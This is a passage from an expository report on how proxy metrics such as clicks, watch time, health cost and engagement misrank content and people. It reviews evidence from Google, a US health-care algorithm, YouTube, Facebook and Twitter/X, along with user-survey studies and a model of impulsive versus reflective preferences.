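The immediate effect is that the fresh draw gets 8 per cent more clicks than the control group. The fixed group sees the same ads on the same day as the fresh draw, so the season affects both equally, but the fixed group clicks 12 per cent less than the fresh draw. Only its history can explain the difference. A short test would show a gain close to 8 per cent for a change that ends in a loss of 5 per cent.

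Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Their research paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), attributes these shifts mainly to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, including both the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it leads to.

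Google used these results to predict long-term effects from short-term metrics. It had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. On phones, where the learning effects were strong, it cut the number of search ads by about 50 per cent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business.

This is again a misranking, because showing more ads on phones scored better on short-term revenue but worse on the long-term measure. The long-term measure still represented Google's business interest, and it reflects users' interests only to the extent that their willingness to click depends on whether the ads were useful to them. The evidence also doesn't establish a decline, which would require phone users to have become worse off than they were under an earlier, lighter ad load.

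Fewer ads are not necessarily better. Stanford's business school describes a 2017 experiment at a search engine with nearly 3 million users, half of whom saw fewer of the most prominent ads for two months. The users who saw more ads expressed higher satisfaction. The engine gave prominent positions only to ads above a quality threshold, so the result is compatible with Google's finding that quality matters most.

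Even a test of two or three months may be too short. Sigerson and colleagues note that at Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of hearing more ads could be more than twice as large after one year as after two months.

### Fewer notifications, and how rare reversals are

For more than a year, Facebook ran an experiment that filtered notifications so that users got only relevant ones, according to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite the company's 2022 account. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. A team that had judged the filter by early time spent would have rejected it. The later measure was still use of the product, as in Facebook's experiment on its quality terms.

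Meta (2022) describes using statistical methods to identify very active Instagram users who would probably see the content without a notification. It sent these users fewer daily digest notifications and reports that the overall user experience improved.

Pinterest tested notification badges, the markers on an app's icon that signal something new. Sigerson and colleagues report that the badges raised daily active users by 7 per cent soon after the test began, and that this gain later shrank to 2.5 per cent. The change was still worth making, but the early figure overstated its benefit almost threefold.

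One workshop participant described how a team could create a gap of this kind by accident. Suppose users who were active after seven days in past experiments also tended to be active after 60. The team then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before, because the notifications caused the visits.

Most of the workshop's participants thought that short tests rarely get the direction of an effect wrong. They said that the published literature overstates how common such reversals are because they are more interesting. In 95 per cent of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The participants named three exceptions: changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing experiments. Bing's degraded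 rankings are an example of the first.

This evidence is only partly reassuring. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that it is limited and selective, because companies run few long experiments and tend to stop early those with very large effects. Agreement between results at two weeks and two months also can't rule out a reversal that takes a year. All of these comparisons use the company's long-term metrics, so they can't detect a gap between those metrics and what users want.

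### A health score that predicted cost

In health care, researchers outside the company checked the proxy against patients' medical records. US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

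The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost is a proxy for the true objective, which is the need for care. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them if they scored above the 55th.

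Obermeyer and colleagues linked the 2013 to 2015 scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to health records, using the number of active chronic conditions as their main reference measure. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8, or 26.3 per cent more for Black patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

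The algorithm was good at predicting cost. At the median score, Black and White patients went on to have nearly equal costs, at $5,147 and $4,995 a year. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poverty, distance, distrust and the way doctors treat Black patients can all keep people from getting the care they need. Predicting cost more accurately would therefore have preserved the bias.

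The score misranked patients, putting some healthier White patients above sicker Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated correcting this by replacing a White patient just above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeating the swap until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This is an idealised benchmark, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year that the algorithm was trying to predict.

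Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data to see what a realistic algorithm could achieve. The algorithms differed only in their label, the outcome that an algorithm learns to predict. The table describes the patients each algorithm put in the top 3 per cent.

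| Label | Black patients in the top group (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) | Share of all costs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 | 10.5 | 16.5 |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0 | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 14.8 | 12.1 |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but changed the other columns much less, which makes the error easy to miss. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured quantity. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, however, presents a method for catching such errors, which identified the least biased of the three labels from only 1,024 patient records.

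Cost was an understandable choice because the programme exists partly to save money, and a health system that cared only about total spending could defend the original ranking. But predicting avoidable costs would fit even the financial goal better, because these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they raise some other kinds of spending, such as primary care.

People chose the wrong target, and the algorithm learned to predict it well. The algorithm did not look for or find tricks to raise its score, and it did not influence what it was predicting. The case is good evidence that a plausible proxy can misrank people on a large scale, but it does not test what happens as optimisation pressure rises.

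The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the model's label from cost to an index that combined cost and health, and kept the rest of the model, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. The reduction describes who would get a high score under the new label. Finding out whether the patients' health improved would take a further study of the programme.

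## What did YouTube and Facebook learn when they surveyed their own users?

Medical records can be used to check whether an algorithm picked the sickest patients. No equivalent record exists for whether a video was worth watching, so the closest substitute is to ask the viewer. YouTube and Facebook both surveyed their users and changed their rankings partly because of the answers. Most public information about YouTube's changes comes from YouTube. More is known about Facebook's because journalists obtained internal documents, many of which the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021.

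### From clicks to watch time to stars

In a 2021 post about its recommendation system, YouTube explains that it found a problem with clicks ten years earlier. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos of fans talking about the match before finding any footage, and each click looked like a success. YouTube therefore added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent.

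Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who argued for the change, treated watch time as almost equivalent to satisfaction. In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) quotes him as saying that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. YouTube set a goal of a billion hours a day, and its engineers looked for changes that would increase watch time by as little as 0.2 per cent. They found about 150 in 2016. If each had added only 0.2 per cent and the gains had compounded, watch time would have grown by 35 per cent. Much of the optimisation pressure therefore came from people deciding which changes to launch.

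YouTube later stopped treating all watch time as equal. In 2015 it began asking viewers in surveys to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. The change implies that YouTube thought watch time had misranked some videos, but it doesn't show how many. Stray noted in 2020 that YouTube had not disclosed how much satisfaction rose after the change.

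YouTube also stopped recommending "trashy, tabloid-style" videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Goodrow recalled that watch time was down by half a per cent after three weeks, but after three months had recovered and risen above its earlier level. YouTube's 2021 post mentions only the later gain. The early result was misleading, as it was in Facebook's experiment on its quality terms.

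### How a few answers become a ranking signal

Few people answer surveys. At a large Google recommender system that Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) describe in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, the response rate was about 2 per cent. A platform that wants to rank by satisfaction has to guess the missing answers:

1. It shows the survey to a random sample of users about videos they have just seen.
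2. It trains a model to predict the answers from what it knows about the user, the video and the context.
3. It uses the model to predict an answer for every video it might recommend to each user.
4. It adds the prediction to the ranking score, next to predicted clicks and watch time.

YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data and compares them with the model's predictions. This tests whether the model can predict survey answers, but not whether those answers reflect how much viewers valued the video.

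Engineers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, have published a version of the last step. In the formula that Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give in *Retentive Relevance*, p is the predicted probability of a favourable answer:

- if p is above 0.76, the video's score rises by a fixed amount α;
- if p is below 0.38, the score falls by β(0.38 − p);
- otherwise the score stays the same.

A video with p = 0.18 therefore loses 0.2β, while one with p = 0.5 keeps its score from the existing system. Meta set the thresholds so that about 80 per cent of boosts and 60 per cent of demotions would be correct.

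The people who answer are also unusual. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher. An invented example shows how this distorts the result:

| Viewers | Surveys shown | Really satisfied | Response rate | Answers | Satisfied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1,000 | 80% | 3% | 30 | 24 |
| Occasional | 1,000 | 40% | 1% | 10 | 4 |

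Of the 40 answers, 28 (70 per cent) are favourable, although only 60 per cent of all the viewers were satisfied. The usual remedy, inverse propensity weighting, divides each answer by the probability of getting it, so each frequent viewer's answer counts for about 33 people and each occasional viewer's for 100. This gives the correct estimate of 1,200 satisfied viewers out of 2,000.

Christakopoulou and colleagues trained a second model to predict which users would respond to surveys and used its predictions as the weights. In a live test, unsatisfying viewing fell overall. It fell most among users who rarely answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most often.

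The correction assumes that the people who respond are typical of their group. If satisfied occasional viewers are also more likely to respond than dissatisfied ones, the estimate is still too high. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that randomisation doesn't solve this, because users in an A/B test can still choose not to answer. If a new ranking made annoyed users ignore the survey, the average rating could rise even if no user was more satisfied.

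The predictions are also weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers, so they account for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Such predictions can still improve a ranking on average over billions of recommendations, but they are a poor guide to whether one person will like one video.

### Facebook's points for interaction

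In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would aim for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). He cited research finding that interacting with other people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Facebook also told investors that changes to video recommendations and other quality changes had cut time spent by about 5 per cent at the end of 2017. Stray treats this as evidence that the company was willing to give up some engagement, but the drop came before the main change to the News Feed, so it does not measure that change's effect.

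Facebook had a second motive for the new ranking, according to internal documents. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, and they wanted the new ranking to reverse the decline.

Facebook's data scientists had little more than a month to choose the weights, according to the documents that Metz (2021) describes for CNN in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback that they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts people would then write. The weights for the first half of 2018 included these:

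| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, including anger | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points for the relationship between the two people, multiplying by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A comment could count as significant if it had at least five different words or word fragments, so a five-word insult from a stranger could earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine unadjusted likes.

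The survey had asked about giving and receiving feedback, not whether people were glad to have read a post. Many respondents put a low value on having their own posts reshared, yet a reshare without text counted five times as much as a like. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told CNN that the research seemed quite limited, since the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook replied that a "significant amount of internal and external research" had led to MSI, that it had tested the scale three times before the launch, and that likes, comments and shares had already counted in its ranking.

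All reactions still had the same weight in December 2019. By September 2020 Facebook had cut the anger reaction to 1.5 points and planned to cut it to zero around the start of October. According to a proposal from that July, staff had asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 was "more externally defendable", so the decision was at least partly about publicity.

### Did the new feed feel more meaningful?

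By Facebook's own measures, MSI at first slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. But by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook.

Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and that many felt their feeds had got worse. They give no percentages and mention no comparison group, so the decline could have had causes other than MSI ranking. Cunningham and colleagues cite two internal comparisons with users who did not receive MSI ranking. In one, the ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. In the other, a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months.

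These comparisons suggest that the new ranking fell short of the goal Zuckerberg had announced, which was to improve well-being. Interactions rose, but satisfaction barely moved and well-being did not measurably change. The comparisons don't show that the new ranking made users worse off than the old one.

Comparing the two groups does, however, miss one kind of harm. If publishers write angrier posts because the ranking rewards them, users in the comparison group will see those posts too. There is some evidence that this happened. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in 2018 that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent because of the algorithm. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more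 clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern held for other large publishers.

The complaints came from several countries and fit the click data, though BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining and political parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their own attacks on opponents. A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would exploit any optimisation in some way and that a team at Facebook worked on limiting this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that such effects come from people and algorithms reacting to each other, and that researchers lack the access to platforms needed to trace the feedback.

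### "Bad for the world", and the cost in visits

Facebook also asked users about individual posts, including whether a post was "worth your time". In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

Facebook also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people. An internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that this was especially true of the top 1 to 2 per cent of posts by reach.

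Facebook trained a model to predict these answers, then demoted posts that users were predicted to call bad for the world. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. In its summary, the team described the results as good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a weaker demotion on a larger set of posts. This left more objectionable content in the feed but did not reduce sessions, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company never made a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the Times had no decision-making authority.

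In 2018 Zuckerberg presented MSI as a way to improve well-being, even if it reduced engagement somewhat, but by 2020 Facebook was treating it as a goal in itself. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", favoured posts that people were likely to comment on or share further along a chain of reshares. Facebook removed it for civic and health content in spring 2020 after tests showed that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider removal but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". A leaked Facebook plan for that test lists MSI and sessions among the "core growth metrics".

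Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* discusses a report that Facebook later reduced political content in general and accepted the resulting fall in usage. An internal presentation warned that this would also remove posts users wanted to see.

Independent researchers have found a similar trade-off. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from a random group of users for six weeks. These users spent about 9 per cent less time on Facebook each day, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Facebook's algorithm kept selecting as much toxic content for them as before, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if Facebook itself replaced toxic posts with better ones.

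### What platform staff say about surveys

Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already using predictions of how users would answer survey questions about individual items. Participants generally believed that weighting quality scores, such as those from paid reviewers or clickbait detectors, often increased long-term retention. The best public evidence for this is Facebook's experiment with its quality terms and YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos.

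The case for surveys is weaker. The paper's abstract states that survey signals can increase retention further, but the results in the body are mixed. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while others did not. The results depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform defined retention. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this question.

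Wording also matters because participants often got different answers when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger other people. They also struggled to get ratings below 4 on a five-point scale, since "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three favourable answers in between.

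A platform can also try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a decision it already wants to make. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was not an independent check on those measures.

### Did the new proxies close the gap or move it?

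Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that surveys can narrow the gap. Meta asked viewers of Reels, its short videos, how well a video matched their interests. Viewers confirmed the match for only 48.3 per cent of the videos that Meta's older rules had classed as matches. A model trained on the survey responses raised this to 63.2 per cent. In an A/B test of the model with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

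But the same survey supplied both the training data and the ratings used to judge the result. Ratings should improve when a system optimises for them, even if the question leaves out something that viewers care about. Asking a different question, or the same question a month later, would be a better test.

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions at Meta, using surveys from 18 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They tested whether adding a user's answer to what Meta already knew made it easier to predict whether the user would come back the next day:

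| Answer added to the model | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0 |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0 |
| How well it matched the user's interests | 78.2 |
| How likely the user was to return for similar posts | 83.0 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. When Meta ranked videos by predicted answers to it for 14 days, sessions rose 0.03 per cent, reported content fell 1.36 per cent and "not interested" clicks fell 2.6 per cent. These results provide some of the public evidence that was missing in 2024, but Bakhshi and colleagues caution that they do not establish long-run value to users.

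It also shows how a gap can move. Returning to the app is the company's goal, and people do return to things that they later wish they had skipped. A company that keeps whichever survey question best predicts return would drop "worth your time" and keep the question closest to its own metric. (Ranking by interest could still raise retention, as Meta reports, because one answer about one video is a much weaker influence than a whole feed of better-matched videos.)

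Some researchers now treat survey answers as the truth. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes them as directly reflecting users' true satisfaction, and *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses them to estimate the bias in behaviour-based satisfaction scores. YouTube is more careful. In a 2021 post, it acknowledged that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and explained that human ratings of quality can overrule satisfaction on such topics. Arab News had reported a similar concern when YouTube began promoting videos it expected people to rate among the best they had recently watched.

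YouTube still lists satisfaction surveys as one of its signals in *Recommendations*, its current public explanation of its recommendation system. In 2025, YouTube executive Todd Beaupré said the company wanted to know how viewers feel as well as what they do, according to Search Engine Journal. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, infers from a 2019 paper by Google engineers that YouTube still puts engagement first. That paper lists both engagement and satisfaction as objectives of the system, and it counts likes as satisfaction. Which objective dominates depends on their relative weights, and YouTube says only that its system follows no set formula.

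## Do people want what engagement-based ranking shows them?

Facebook and YouTube wrote the questions for their own user surveys and decided which answers to publish. Independent researchers have run similar checks on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) without the company's help. The site offers two timelines. An algorithm ranks one, mainly by predicting what the user will engage with. The other, which researchers can use as a baseline, shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first.

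### What users said about each tweet

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their algorithmic timeline while hiding the page from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the chronological timeline. Participants then rated the tweets from both timelines in random order.

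For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter: yes, no or indifferent. In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the full distribution of answers, from 1,730 completed surveys:

| Tweets | Answer | Chronological timeline (%) | Algorithmic timeline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | 62.6 | 64.8 |
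| All | No | 13.4 | 13.3 |
| Political | Yes | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| Political | No | 16.2 | 22.0 |

Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. Because the second comparison is only between political tweets, it does not reflect a general dislike of politics. The standard deviation is that of average ratings across users.

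The two results are compatible because most tweets are not political. If a fifth of the tweets in each timeline were political, the rise in the unwanted share of political tweets from 16.2 to 22.0 per cent would add a little over one percentage point to the overall share of unwanted tweets. That overall share stayed level, so the algorithm would have had to reduce the unwanted share of other tweets by about 1.5 points.

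Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic timeline than with the chronological one. Users' ratings also favoured the algorithmic timeline overall, but only slightly. The algorithm misranked political tweets, selecting ones that users wanted less than those they would have seen without it.

The political tweets the algorithm selected were also angrier. Readers judged that 62 per cent of them expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the chronological timeline, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations by the study's main measure. The share expressing hostility towards the other political side was also higher, at 44 per cent against 37. GPT-4's labels for the same tweets gave similar results.

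Readers reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier, after reading the algorithm's tweets. Their anger rose by 0.27 standard deviations and their happiness by 0.12. Milli and colleagues had predicted that happiness would rise and the other three emotions would fall, because companies test their rankings for whether users come back.

Anger may not be the only reason people disliked the political tweets. About three-quarters of participants leaned left, and the algorithm doubled the right-leaning share of the political tweets these users saw, from 8 to 16 per cent. Some of the "no" answers may therefore have been objections to the other side's views. The algorithmic timeline may not have been purely engagement-based either. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the algorithmic timelines and 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer alleged at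 the time that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which Musk denied.

### A week with each timeline

Rating twenty tweets in a survey is quite different from using Twitter. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, instead studied 243 people as they used Twitter in late 2023. After a week of normal use, a browser extension restricted each person's home page to one randomly chosen timeline for a week, then to the other for a week.

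People loaded about 700 more tweets in their algorithmic week than in their chronological week, and liked, commented on or reposted about 20 more. But their satisfaction with the site did not differ significantly, at 3.21 on a five-point scale in the algorithmic week and 3.23 in the chronological week. This is a clear case of shortfall, since people used the site much more without being detectably more satisfied.

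Satisfaction was significantly higher, at 3.38, in the week of normal use. People may have missed being able to switch between timelines, since 43 per cent had seen tweets from both that week. The normal week always came first, so they may also have grown tired of the study. The experiment may understate the difference between the timelines too, because two-thirds of the tweets people saw in the normal week came from other parts of the site, such as profile pages.

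The two studies' findings on politics seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. Milli and colleagues found more partisan tweets in the algorithmic timeline, while Wang and colleagues found that its news came from sources that were less extreme and less in line with the user's politics. Wang and colleagues scored the news outlets that tweets linked to, and fewer than 2 per cent of tweets had such a link. A partisan tweet without a link therefore counted only in the first study. Both teams found that the algorithm can show people more content from the other political side, at least if they lean left.

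### Do feeds reflect people's values?

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the posts in people's feeds with the values those people said they held. They recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Their list of values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. The comparison had four steps:

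1. Participants answered a survey about their own values.
2. A language model trained on people's annotations scored how strongly each post expressed each value.
3. A statistical model estimated how expressing a value changed a post's chance of getting from the accounts a user followed into the algorithmic "For You" feed.
4. For each user, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the user's own values and the values that the feed favoured. It is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

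They made the same comparison for the posts that users liked, reposted and replied to in the following 24 hours.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values favoured by the feed | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

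People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm's selection from those accounts had a slight negative correlation with those values (−0.15 on average). It favoured posts about obeying rules, tradition and the security of society, and disfavoured posts about caring and dependability. A second study again found a gap between the parties, with correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore stronger for Democrats than for Republicans.

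Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If users argue with posts they object to, the algorithm can learn to show them more such posts, which leads to more arguments.

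There is little evidence for this loop. The data on personal engagement covered 961 events from 149 people, so if 6.8 per cent were replies, the result is based on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. But comments by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, give it some support. 404 Media quotes him in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction). He also said that X had reduced ragebait roughly tenfold the month before by giving predicted replies much more weight on friends' posts.

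In the study, likes and reposts made up most of the engagement, and they went mainly to posts that matched users' values. Stanford's summary of the research, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

The correlations are also less direct evidence than the ratings in Milli and colleagues' study. Someone who cares little about tradition may still want to read about it, and a correlation of −0.15 is weak. The results show that the feed favours different values from the ones people say they hold, but they don't establish that it shows people posts they don't want.

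### How the same behaviour can have two meanings

A company that cared only about its users' happiness could still build a feed they regret using. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may wish the host would take the bowl away.

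Their mathematical model gives each user two selves. If an item tempts the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it can foresee how much time the impulsive self is likely to waste. The model uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
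- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. This gives:

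items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The following example sets v = 2 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more tempting | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Too tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

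The company can see how many items the user views but not their value to the user. The second and third feeds both raise the count from 5 to 8, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. If the company keeps making the feed more tempting, engagement rises until the visit is worth nothing to the user. Beyond that point, the reflective self stops opening the app, and engagement drops suddenly from 10 to zero. The model may explain why some people use an app heavily and then delete it.

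More tempting content may also be more valuable, so it isn't always worse. Suppose that in the original feed v rises by 0.8p, so that it would be 2.4 at p = 0.5. The net value then rises from 5 to 6 at p = 0.5 and falls back to 5 at p = 0.75, where the user views 8 items instead of 5. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, use also rose while satisfaction stayed the same. This similarity doesn't show that temptation was the cause, but such a result doesn't necessarily mean that the extra content was worthless.

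Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable in only two ways. It can be more tempting, or it can hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos replacing a short one that would have been enough. Bing's bug was similar, since people had to search more to find what they needed. If no content is very tempting and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising value.

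### Which preference counts?

The model treats the reflective self's wishes as what the person really wants. Many economists would object, because they traditionally trust the preferences people reveal through their choices over the ones they state. What people say may not predict what they do, and they may give the answer they think a researcher wants. Someone who says in a survey that they don't want angry political tweets, but reads them anyway, may just be giving a respectable answer.

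People may also interpret a question differently from how the researchers meant it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, participants distinguished news that draws engagement from news that an ideal feed should prioritise. Their choices partly reflected concerns about what other people should see. They also considered the balance of views across the whole feed, which ratings of individual posts can't capture.

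This objection applies most to the political tweets. If people had idealised all their answers in Milli and colleagues' survey, one might expect them to have rated the algorithm's tweets lower in general, but they rated them slightly higher. The misranking appeared in political tweets, where people are most tempted to give respectable answers, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the 0.18 reflects what people want for themselves.

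There is also evidence that people mean their stated preferences. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But with the second kind, they felt their time was better spent, and they were more willing to pay for the service and more inclined to use it again. These results are still mostly self-reported. Enjoyment is also a reasonable measure of success, so which recommendations did better depends on the measure.

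Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement can be trusted, rather than to replace it. A company could ask people how long they had wanted to spend on the app and compare the answers with how long they stayed. In the model, the difference is the p/(1 − p) items that only the impulsive self wanted. The company shouldn't simply minimise this difference, since people who never open the app have no regrets about using it. It could also check whether people rate longer sessions more highly. If ratings rise with session length and then fall, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming.

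### What happens when people's answers rank the feed?

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten rated highest, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithmic timeline.

But the feed became less hostile mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those they reported after reading the algorithm's tweets. A feed that follows people's answers may therefore show them fewer attacks on their own side without reducing the attacks on the other side that they enjoy.

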